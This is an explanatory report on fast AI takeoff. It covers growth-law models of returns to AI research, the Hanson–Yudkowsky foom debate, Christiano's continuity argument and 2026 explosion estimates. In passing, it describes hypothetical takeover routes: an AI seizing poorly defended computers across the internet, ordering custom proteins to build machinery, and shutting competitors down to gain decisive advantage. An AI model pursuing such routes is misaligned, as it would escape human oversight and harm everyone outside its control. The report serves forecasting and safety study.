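# Fast AI takeoff: whether its premises are consistent, and how self-improvement models differ from models of technology adoption

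## What fast takeoff claims and which premises it needs

A *fast takeoff* is a period in which progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that would have taken years happens in months or less. People who think one is possible usually argue that AI systems are learning to do the research that produces better AI systems, so each improvement could hasten the next. The strongest version, a *single-system explosion*, adds that one project or system would pull far ahead of all the others. People often call both claims "fast takeoff", although much more has to be true for the second to hold.

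"Fast takeoff" has never had a settled definition. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects six decades of competing terms, including a 2018 test by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Under that test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than the growth rate the economist Robin Hanson estimated in 2008, when he put the doubling time of the world economy at about fifteen years. Christiano's test measures the output of the whole economy, which could lag well behind progress in AI itself.

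### Good's argument and the rate it leaves out

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once people had a good enough machine they could set it to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". The widely quoted version is from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

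"Unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only a little better, and that machine's successor may improve on it by even less. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives a toy case in which each generation gains half as much as the one before. If the starting level is 1 and the first gain is one half, the levels run 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, always rising but never reaching 2.

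Good left out a premise that the philosopher David Chalmers later called the *proportionality thesis*, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the premise as a fraction, in which intelligence rises at a rate equal to "optimization power" (roughly, the skilled effort that goes into improvement) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve). As *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) reconstructs Bostrom's argument, acceleration follows only if recalcitrance is low enough.

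*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) treats takeoff as a question of returns on reinvestment. It borrows the number *k* from nuclear physics, where *k* is the number of neutrons that one neutron goes on to produce. If *k* is below 1, the process fizzles. If *k* is near 1, it compounds steadily, as economies already do, and if *k* is well above 1, it explodes. The process would fizzle, for example, if the return on work were only the logarithm of the work done. In base ten, 1,000 units of work would return 3, and reinvesting those 3 would raise the return only to 3.0013, after which it would hardly change.

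Yudkowsky's nuclear example also shows that *k* alone doesn't determine how long each round takes. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, ran at *k* = 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes, because it depended on a small fraction of neutrons that emerge late. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same *k*, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to minds, but the arithmetic still applies. The gain per round and the *generation time*, the time one round takes, are separate facts, and Good's argument establishes neither.

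### Four conditions that one phrase covers

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, pull apart four conditions that Good's sentence runs together.

- A *feedback loop* exists when a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. Most technologies arguably have one, and AI has had them for a long time.
- *R&D automatability* holds when AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Humans might still do the work, because of regulation or slow uptake.
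- *Self-sustaining acceleration* holds when AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing hardware ("compute").
- An *intelligence explosion* occurs when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

Meeting one condition on this list does not guarantee meeting the next. Feedback can be weak, and fully automated research can still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can outpace every exponential curve without reaching infinity in finite time.

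The definition of an intelligence explosion is the most likely to mislead, because other authors use the phrase for something much milder. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include OpenAI and Anthropic staff, defines it as AI compressing years of advances into months or less. That is a fast takeoff, but it doesn't involve infinite growth. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity either. The usual view is that the equations stop fitting the world some time before the date when they reach infinity.

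The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is even more ambiguous. In a July 2026 note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, described three current uses. Some people apply the term to any feedback from AI capabilities to better AI, some only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and some only to AI that develops its successor with no human help. The researchers stopped using it as a technical term. Ord still uses it in the widest sense, which includes cases where humans do nearly all the work and cases where the gains die out. RSI in that sense is already happening, but this does not establish whether takeoff will be fast.

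### A growth law with three regimes

To get from feedback to acceleration takes a statement about rates. Chan and colleagues use a form that is common in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is its rate of improvement, and E is effective research labour, human or artificial. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait to work on the same problem. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. A fixed team improves the software by the same percentage every year if β = 0, but by the same absolute amount, and so a shrinking percentage, if β = 1.

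The exponents 1−β and λ are both elasticities. An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by one percent and the other inputs stay fixed. If λ is 0.5, one percent more research labour increases progress by about half a percent.

Suppose humans do all the research and their number stays constant. The growth rate of A then falls as A rises, for any β above zero. This fits the history of industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more effort. Now suppose AI does all the research. If better software gives proportionally more AI researchers on the same hardware, E rises in step with A, and the law becomes dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β), with c a constant. The growth rate is now c·A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ exceeds β. This means the ratio r = λ/β, called the *returns to research effort*, must be above 1.

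| Regime | Returns | Three successive doublings of A |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential | r below 1 | 2 years, 4 years, 8 years |
| Exponential | r equal to 1 | 2 years, 2 years, 2 years |
| Faster than exponential | r above 1 | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months |

These rows set λ−β at −1, 0 and 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, so doubling times change more gradually when λ−β is closer to zero. The bottom row matches a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord recounts. In that model, AI researchers double the speed of the chips they run on, so they do the next round of work in half the time. If this continued without limit, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

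Chan and colleagues, who cite central estimates of r above 1 for AI research, concede that E may not rise in step with A when software gains make AI systems cleverer instead of cheaper to run, because nobody knows how many extra researchers a cleverer system is worth. Papers also define r differently. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. Under both definitions, growth slows when r is below 1 and accelerates when r is above 1, but the two values generally differ except at 1, so an estimate from one paper cannot be used directly in the other's equation.

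*Diffusion* is a different quantity, the share of potential users who have adopted a technology, along with the changes in work that make it productive. Because a share cannot exceed 100 percent, an adoption curve has to flatten even if the technology keeps improving. The growth law has no built-in ceiling, although physical limits will impose one at some point. A technology may keep spreading for decades after it stops improving, and an AI system could improve tenfold inside a laboratory before any outside customer uses it. The equations that economists fitted to the adoption of hybrid corn therefore give no estimate of r, but they can inform any step in the takeoff argument that requires people or firms to start using something.

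### Five premises

Rapid acceleration rests on three premises. The first, the *automation premise*, is that AI can do the research that improves AI. The second, the *returns premise*, is that each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next one (r above 1 in the growth law). The returns premise has to hold over a wide range of A, not just at today's value. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level routines that run on AI chips. If kernel efficiency is 50 percent, it can double only once, however good the researchers are.

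The *software-only premise* is that the self-improvement loop can run on roughly fixed hardware, with short enough cycles. This matters because new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, while a lab can use improved software almost at once. But experiments need compute, and a single large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that work against an explosion. Hard-to-automate tasks bear on the automation premise, diminishing returns bear on the returns premise, and both scarce compute or data and slow processes bear on the software-only premise.

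If the three premises all hold for long enough, years of progress would happen in months. They are sufficient for a fast takeoff, but it is less clear whether all three are necessary. Chan and colleagues estimate that once expert-level AI costs no more to run than current systems, one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands of people. If E rises a hundredfold, which is a cautious assumption, and λ is 0.5, progress immediately becomes ten times faster, whatever the value of r. If r is below 1, progress would then slow, but several years' worth of advances might arrive first. The returns premise must also hold for this burst to become a self-sustaining acceleration.

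The three premises don't determine which lab, if any, gets ahead. Every lab might automate its research in the same year and keep learning from the others, in which case the whole field would advance quickly without any one lab in control. An intelligence explosion in a single system needs two premises in addition to these three.

The *retention premise* is that the gains stay with the project that made them. Speed alone widens gaps, as Ord points out. If two projects follow the same path three months apart and capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19 percent ahead; if capability doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of eight. But this calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader in those three months. *Spillovers*, gains that reach other developers through publication, staff moves, copying or theft, shorten the lag. Yudkowsky's sketch of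 an "extremely local" takeoff includes the conditions needed for retention: few leading projects, little publication, and improvements so specific to one system's code that no rival can easily use them.

The *conversion premise* is that a lead in capability becomes power or output in the world before others adapt. In that sketch, a seven-day lead grows into a large technological gap, and the leading AI can shut its competitors down. Bostrom's argument has a similar step, from an intelligence explosion to a "decisive strategic advantage". This premise depends on how fast adoption happens, and on everything else that takes time outside a data centre. Chan and colleagues think an explosion could severely erode checks on power, but they also allow that scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation might hold back even systems that are superhuman in every domain.

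### What it takes for the premises to be consistent

A set of premises is consistent if a single possible course of events makes all of them true at once, with the same quantities taking the same values throughout. This is a stricter test than whether each premise is plausible on its own. If each of the five premises had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the three for rapid acceleration would all hold about half the time, and all five would hold about a third of the time. But the premises are not independent. Some support each other, since an AI capable enough to take over research may also be good at turning a lead into power, while others make each other less likely.

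The automation premise can hold even if the conversion premise fails. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow kind. AI might therefore automate the work of optimising AI, where a computer can check results quickly, and remain mediocre at work where feedback is slow and costly. The premises for acceleration in algorithms would then hold, but the resulting lead would bring little advantage elsewhere.

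A subtler failure comes from applying a number measured for a whole field to a single firm. Estimating returns to AI research requires a count of research labour, and the estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on count the unique authors who have published papers in a domain. E is then the labour of everyone who published, and A is progress that drew on all their ideas. If we add the retention premise, and ten equal labs that shared everything stop sharing, each is left with a tenth of the former labour. Its progress then slows to a tenth of the old pace at λ = 1, and to about a third at λ = 0.5. β may rise as well, because a lab without access to other labs' findings could exhaust its own good ideas sooner. A single secretive lab avoids most of this loss if the other nine still publish, but it then depends on their openness, and those nine can also read each other's work.

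The mismatch does not rule out a single-system explosion, because a lab whose automated workforce outnumbered all the human researchers in the field might no longer need anyone else's papers. But that lab's conditions would be far from any in which λ or β has been measured, and the field-wide estimate would not show that its own returns stayed above 1.

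## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate: one project or the whole economy

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing on a blog about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some later writing. They called this explosion "foom." Yudkowsky used the word to mean that, within weeks or hours, an AI would become far smarter than anything else around and could then deliver technology that would take humans decades to develop.

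Hanson expected rapid change too, although people often remember the debate as one between fast and slow takeoff. He extrapolated from earlier jumps in the growth rate of the world economy, and Yudkowsky took him to be predicting that output would double every month after the next jump. Yudkowsky said that most critics objected to the "fast" part of his scenario, whereas Hanson objected to the "local" part. Hanson could accept rapid acceleration across the whole economy and still reject an explosion within a single system.

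### Yudkowsky's case for a fast, local rise

Yudkowsky's main argument, in the post "Recursive Self-Improvement", was that an AI could improve the process that makes the improvements. Natural selection produced human brains, but the genes it selected hardly ever changed how natural selection works. Human brains then produced science and industry, but nobody has rewritten the brain's own circuitry. In both cases, a more or less fixed process produced better and better products. An AI that found a better way to store and retrieve memories could install it in itself, and would then use it in all its later work.

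Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting interest. A bond that pays $10 a year has paid $30 after three years if the owner spends the interest, but if the owner buys more bonds with it, the total grows exponentially. The equation changes from y = f(t) to dy/dt = f(y), so the rate of growth depends on the level already reached. Human progress was roughly exponential even with fixed brains, and Yudkowsky reasoned that an AI able to improve itself would either progress much faster or gain almost nothing. A compiler that optimises its own code is an example of the second outcome, because it becomes perhaps 50 percent faster once and repeating the process brings no further gains. He argued that growth would proceed at a pace humans could follow only if the law of diminishing returns were "exactly right", which he likened to flying through a keyhole.

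The keyhole is wider than this suggests. In the growth law set out earlier, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes two years. If λ−β is 0.1, the time per doubling falls to one year after ten doublings; if λ−β is −0.1, it rises to four years. Over those ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, neither case looks much like a flat line or an explosion.

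Yudkowsky did not estimate where AI research falls, because he thought jumps and bottlenecks would defeat any quantitative model. In the comments under his post *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he defended the keyhole by comparing human timescales to livable temperatures, which are rare because most of the universe is much hotter or colder. A reader replied that AI starts out on a human timescale because humans do the work of improving it, possibly for many years.

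Yudkowsky also expected a few deep insights to matter more than many small ones. Calculus made many physics problems easier, and he predicted a similar jump once an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

Extra hardware could also turn a slow process into a fast one. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors whose planned improvements would take another fifty years. The AI might then take over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rent more. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made its progress only ten times faster, the improvements would take five years instead of fifty. This version relies less on the software-only premise, because the hardware doesn't stay fixed, but the AI has to acquire a great many computers quickly.

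Yudkowsky cited the evolution of brains as evidence that small design changes can matter so much. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA, and their lineages separated only a few million years ago. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size. Natural selection applied roughly constant pressure throughout, and progress did not slow as brains approached the human level. Yudkowsky inferred that the search for better brain designs had not met diminishing returns up to that point.

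In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky guessed that one improvement in hominid minds had led to another: hominids started with roughly a chimpanzee's ability to model others, and using it led them to model themselves better. *New report*, the post that announced his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, adds a subtler reading of the fossils. If hominid brains kept growing, extra brain tissue must have become more and more useful, presumably because the wiring had improved.

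All this is evidence about the returns premise, though Yudkowsky called the gap between humans and chimpanzees only a light suggestion of a threshold. It is weaker evidence that an AI's gains would stay with one project. In *Surprised by Brains* (2008), he imagines a sceptic from before human history who insists that chimpanzees will keep up by trading ideas with hominids. The chimpanzees didn't keep up, but a commenter on the post pointed out that useful genes rarely cross between species, so improvements in the human brain could spread only as humans themselves spread. Within the human species, people copy one another's innovations all the time. The dispute is over whether AI projects would have as little spillover between them as humans and chimpanzees did, which was almost none.

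Yudkowsky's direct argument for retention was that AI projects were too different to share much. As he saw the field in 2008, researchers might download example data but never bought ready-made knowledge to plug into a new system. Even two AIs running the same code could each see an apple and form concepts that the other couldn't read. An AI would find it much easier to change its own source code than to sell the change to an AI with a different design. If sharing remained this hard until takeoff began, each project's improvements would stay within that project.

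### Hanson's case for a shared rise

Hanson began the exchange with "Fund UberTool?", which imagines a company, UberTool Corp, whose tools are good at improving one another. The company may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them only to make its toolmakers more productive. It plans to enter and dominate most industries once its costs are low enough. Hanson asked readers what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

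He then described the nearest thing to UberTool he knew of. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext, and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had foreseen the future of computing in more detail than almost anyone, and he had a skilled group working on this kind of loop. But their tools did not make them radically more productive, even at making tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

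Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He later made the same point about cities. New York works well because people got many details right over a long time, mostly by trial and error, and nobody expects a brilliant theory to produce a city that suddenly outclasses all the others.

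UberTool satisfies the retention premise by design, but if Hanson is right, this lowers its returns, because a firm with no customers has no outside users to find its mistakes and little income to pay for the next round. Yudkowsky found it "flabbergasting" that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI, since a mouse doesn't change its user's brain. When Hanson listed the factors that let one competitor pull far ahead, Yudkowsky agreed with all of them but wanted to add "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't.

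The answer depends on the automation premise. Engelbart couldn't copy his engineers, but a company with automated AI researchers could run thousands of copies, which would both build and use the tools for AI research. So the UberTool objection is fairly weak against a secret loop that improves AI. It is stronger against the last step of the plan, in which UberTool would have to dominate other industries, because a thousand copies of an AI researcher would lack the small insights that come from working in those industries, such as what goes wrong in a hospital or a steelworks.

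Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, had already traced this sort of plan to a habit among futurists. They imagine space colonies, tabletop factories, and AI systems that need very little from anyone else, although the worldwide division of labour made people rich. He argued that a "local singularity" requires an area of technology where progress depends only on advances in that area, and where a small group can keep producing those advances at will. That progress must also be enough for the group to take over nearly everything else. In this report's terms, the first requirement is that the group can keep improving alone, and the second is the conversion premise.

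But a firm can pull ahead without being self-sufficient. It can buy chips and read everyone else's papers while publishing nothing. Hanson partly answers this in his list of factors, where he says that when firms need inputs from one another, the winner's suppliers gain too. This limits how much of the new wealth one project captures, but selling chips to the leading lab doesn't teach the chipmaker how the lab's AI works.

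Hanson's other evidence was the history of growth. He counted three transitions since our ancestors diverged from other apes: the arrival of humans, farming, and industry. Early life seems to have wiped out every rival form on Earth, but farming and industry spread across many competitors, with much smaller gaps between winners and losers. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily and to more shared standards. Yet a growth mode shared by millions of people can still go badly for everyone outside it, as when, by Hanson's own account, farmers displaced hunters.

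Hanson also checked Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the process that produces improvements matter most, the biggest accelerations should coincide with natural selection and human culture, and the next biggest with cells, sex, writing, and science. He didn't find that pattern. The three human transitions raised growth by similar amounts, and writing can hardly have caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

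Yudkowsky replied that growth in numbers is a poor measure of better design. A wolf that hunts 20 percent better but burns 10 percent more energy a day is an improvement, but the land can support fewer of them. That's a fair point, but it leaves his theory with less historical support. Hanson asked why anyone should worry that the next such improvement would cause a speedup if they hadn't caused the earlier ones.

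### Christiano's continuity argument

Neither man said much about the period when an AI is somewhat useful for AI research but not yet great at it. Paul Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds is mostly about that period. He argued that someone will probably build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is great at it. The mediocre one would already speed up research and earn money, so the world would have begun to change before the great one arrived.

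Christiano gave a related answer to the evidence from brains. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so their failure at both doesn't show that a mind slightly worse than ours must be useless. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they are likely to find the ones of intermediate ability.

A rise without gaps can still be very fast. Suppose it takes two years of work at the human pace to get from a mediocre AI researcher to a good one, and another two to get from a good one to a great one. If the mediocre AI doubles the pace of research, the first step takes a year. If the good one multiplies the pace by ten, the second step takes about ten weeks. A rival four months behind would still be on the first step when the leader finished the second. Christiano himself expects very rapid growth. His argument undercuts the idea of a project going from nothing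 to dominance without warning, but rivals might still be unable to use the warning to catch up.

Christiano's test by doublings of world output turns this into a prediction. If takeoff is slow in his sense, output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. During those four years the economy would grow by an average of about 19 percent a year, several times the present rate, and almost everyone would notice.

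In a written exchange with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that economic output was the wrong thing to watch, because regulation and slow institutions keep new technology out of much of the economy. AI research might therefore jump while output barely moved. He could be right that research would jump first, but then the leading AI would have to gain power by a route that avoids those same institutions.

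Yudkowsky had already suggested such a shortcut in 2008, when he supposed that an AI could order custom proteins over the internet and use them to build molecular machinery. Hanson pointed out that a week-old AI that had done nothing visible in the world except place a mail order would have to be intelligent enough to know how to build a small manufacturing industry more powerful than everyone else's. The slower ordinary adoption is, the more the conversion premise depends on a shortcut like this.

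In 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies questions about the future of AI, published an investigation of how often technologies jump, covering 37 technological trends. For each trend, the researchers estimated how many years of progress at the earlier rate a new event had delivered at once. They found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century's worth. These included the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per unit of weight, and a 1987 material that superconducts at much higher temperatures than its predecessors.

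Large jumps do happen, but these ten can't give a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A jump in one measure also needn't give its maker a lasting lead. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from stolen designs. The retention premise and Christiano's argument both concern what happens during such a lag, and four years would be very long if AI were doing years of research every month.

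### The predictions after large language models

A 2023 retrospective, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, scores predictions from the debate on which strong evidence had since emerged. It scores them by which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened. Two of the items involve Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand as millions of logical statements, and brain emulation, a detailed scan of a human brain that runs on a computer.

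| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer, according to the retrospective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulations? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily exchange what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help others? | Rarely | Often | Hanson |
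| What matters most for progress? | Algorithms | Accumulated content and computing power | Hanson |

The overall verdict slightly favors Hanson, although weighting the topics differently would give anything from a draw to a clear win for him. The three topics he won also bear more directly on takeoff than the other two. AI developers have converged on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer, so a better transformer helps with speech and images as well as text. Engineers routinely reuse parts of one trained network in another. They can also average the parameters of two image generators that started from the same model and get a sensible blend. Yudkowsky had expected such systems to be unreadable to each other.

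This removes his main reason for believing that gains would stay within one project, but not every reason, because the owners of compatible systems can still refuse to share. Most of the convergence happened while AI laboratories were publishing their methods. A company that wants to keep an advance to itself now has to rely on secrecy, on security against theft, or on moving too fast for anyone to copy it. Formal models of secrecy and measurements of developers' actual leads therefore matter more to the retention premise than anything either man wrote about architecture.

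The computing power behind recent progress challenges another part of Yudkowsky's picture. In 2008 he guessed that a desktop computer of the day, or maybe one from 1996, could run a roughly human-level mind. The retrospective dates the deep learning boom from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system whose makers used graphics chips to train a much larger network. It says that the computing power used in training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020. A project that needs a huge data centre can't easily grow unnoticed in a basement. But this is how much computing power human researchers needed, and an AI that designs its own successor might need much less.

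Yudkowsky had also described a path that he said would count against him "to some degree". On this path, programmers push an AI that does little to modify itself up to roughly the human level, and adding hardware alone can't make its intelligence explode, perhaps because it already uses so much. Large language models have followed that path more closely than the one he thought most likely. On the other hand, he argued that an AI able to do biology research at a human standard could also learn many other jobs, whereas he thought Hanson pictured an economy of narrow specialists. The same large language model can now write code, translate, and answer medical questions.

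None of these items tests foom itself. Yudkowsky gave no date for it, so its absence by 2023 is weak evidence against it. *Foom & Doom 1* returns to the old scenario, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks, or months on very little computing power. Anyone who expects a new kind of AI to replace large language models can argue that the record since 2012 is about the wrong technology. Those who expect takeoff to come from systems like today's can still look for the trigger Yudkowsky named. He expected the real explosion to begin once an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, and he said the AI should not keep improving at a smooth, steady rate after that.

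## The 2026 calculation that returns to AI research exceed the explosion threshold

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued for weeks about the returns on AI research without measuring them. Chan and colleagues have an estimate, and they work out what it implies in the supplementary materials to their paper, in a calculation short enough to check line by line. They find that if AI systems took over all AI research, returns stayed at the level estimated from past data, and no other bottleneck emerged, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

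### From two exponents to 17 months

The calculation uses the growth law set out earlier and assumes full automation, so research labour E is proportional to software quality A (E = kA, where k is a constant). Chan and colleagues call this proportionality "potentially questionable" when better software makes AI cleverer instead of cheaper to run.

With E = kA, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages across three subfields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes 76 percent as long as the one before. The growth rate rises tenfold after A doubles log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times.

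The calculation uses 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Nine doublings, each 76 percent as long as the one before, add up to about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The table shows the same calculation for r = 1 and r = 0.73, the bottom of the 90 percent interval for computer vision, one of the three subfields. β stays at 1.01, and only λ changes.

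| Returns to research effort (r) | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 0.73 | 4.5 months | 9.5 months | 20 months | 8 years |

In every row, AI does all the research and each system helps to build a better one. Progress still slows when r is 0.73, falling to less than a fifth of its original pace after nine doublings. The difference between the rows would be hard to see at first. After one year, software would be about 13 times better in the top row, 6 times better in the middle row and 5 times better in the bottom row.

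Even in the top row, most of the acceleration comes late. The 8.5 doublings would take a little over three years at today's pace, so progress over the 17 months averages only about twice that pace. The equation reaches infinity roughly two months later. Chan and colleagues say this cannot happen, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Their tenfold figure therefore comes from a part of the curve close to where the equation must fail.

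The tenfold figure also covers only software, whereas recent AI progress has come from growing compute as well. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated a similar loop with compute held constant. They count three years of overall AI progress as six years of software progress, so by their count, software that improves ten times as fast brings overall progress at about five times the recent pace. Their simulations gave about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of overall progress would fit into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten years would. They say the exact numbers shouldn't be trusted, but they take seriously the conclusion that progress over a year could easily be more than three times faster.

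The 17 months may be too long in one respect, because the calculation leaves out the sudden jump to millions of automated researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that number from tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives about 20 million automated researchers. This estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and it assumes that expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's systems.

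But the growth law gives absurd results for a jump that large. With λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase in research labour would immediately make progress about 16,000 times faster. Chan and colleagues don't claim this would happen, and they warn that economists have tested models of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year.

### Where the exponents come from

Ho and Whitfill estimated the exponents in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay that the research organisation Epoch AI published in November 2025. They mainly argued that existing data are too weak to settle the question. When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research input. If software quality doubles three times while research input doubles twice, r is 1.5.

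Ho and Whitfill measured software quality using existing estimates of how fast each subfield had improved, and measured research input by counting publications. In their appendix, they describe the input measure as the number of papers, whereas Chan and colleagues describe it as the number of unique authors in a field. Ho and Whitfill selected the papers by topic label from OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work. For language models, they used the labels "natural language processing" and "deep learning".

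A count of papers gives more weight to researchers who publish more, which may be an advantage. But it leaves out people who train models at companies and publish nothing, as well as ideas from neighbouring fields. The transformer, for example, uses "residual connections", shortcuts between the layers of a network that owe much to work in computer vision, and the count for language doesn't include that work. Because r depends only on growth rates, missing labour does not bias the estimate if it grew at the same rate as the labour in the count. The true r is higher than the estimate if the missing labour grew more slowly, and lower if it grew faster.

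The central estimate of r was 1.26 for computer vision (90 percent interval 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21). For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, the interval was 0.38 to 2.71. All three central estimates are above 1, which is some evidence for the returns premise, but only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. The estimates also come from the same method, so many of its errors would affect all three.

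The individual exponents are less trustworthy than their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should keep the gain below double. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 in earlier estimates unrealistic, but hope that the ratio is still reasonably accurate. It might be, because they had a single average rate of software progress for each subfield, and they could infer a lot about λ/β from that rate but very little about λ or β alone. The split between the two must depend heavily on the priors, the assumptions made before using any data.

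This matters a great deal for the 17-month estimate, because r determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference λ−β determines how quickly. If both exponents were half as large, at 0.70 and 0.505, r would still be 1.39, but each doubling would take 87 percent as long as the last, and the tenfold pace would arrive after about 32 months. Software would also have to improve about 130,000-fold by then, compared with about 370-fold in the original calculation. The data give some support for an r above 1, but much less for any particular date.

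The 4.5-month first doubling adds to the problem. Elsewhere in their appendix, Ho and Whitfill use a slower rate for language models, about threefold a year, or a doubling every 7.6 months. At that starting rate, with the same exponents, progress would take 29 months to become ten times faster. Chan and colleagues combined a rate of progress from one study with returns from another, but a faster rate of progress in the original data would also have changed the estimate of r.

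Chan and colleagues discuss several reasons why the estimate of r might be wrong. The most serious reason it might be too high is that compute grew quickly throughout the period. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, help a great deal in large training runs but very little in small ones. Estimates of r count the whole gain as a result of research, though part of it would not have appeared without the extra compute. If compute stopped growing, the same research would bring less progress.

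This bias could be large. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites experiments in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a roughly 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose value depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, leaving only 2.6 for everything else. Research on fixed hardware could still achieve more than a 2.6-fold gain, because a lab that already has a huge data centre can keep finding methods that work at that size. It would lose only the extra benefit of moving to a larger size.

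Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out post-training (the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant or agent) and better software for letting models use tools. They also treat a cleverer researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. If no number of ordinary researchers can replace one genius, gains in ability add more to research labour than the calculation includes. There is no obvious way to tell whether these errors outweigh the bias from growing compute.

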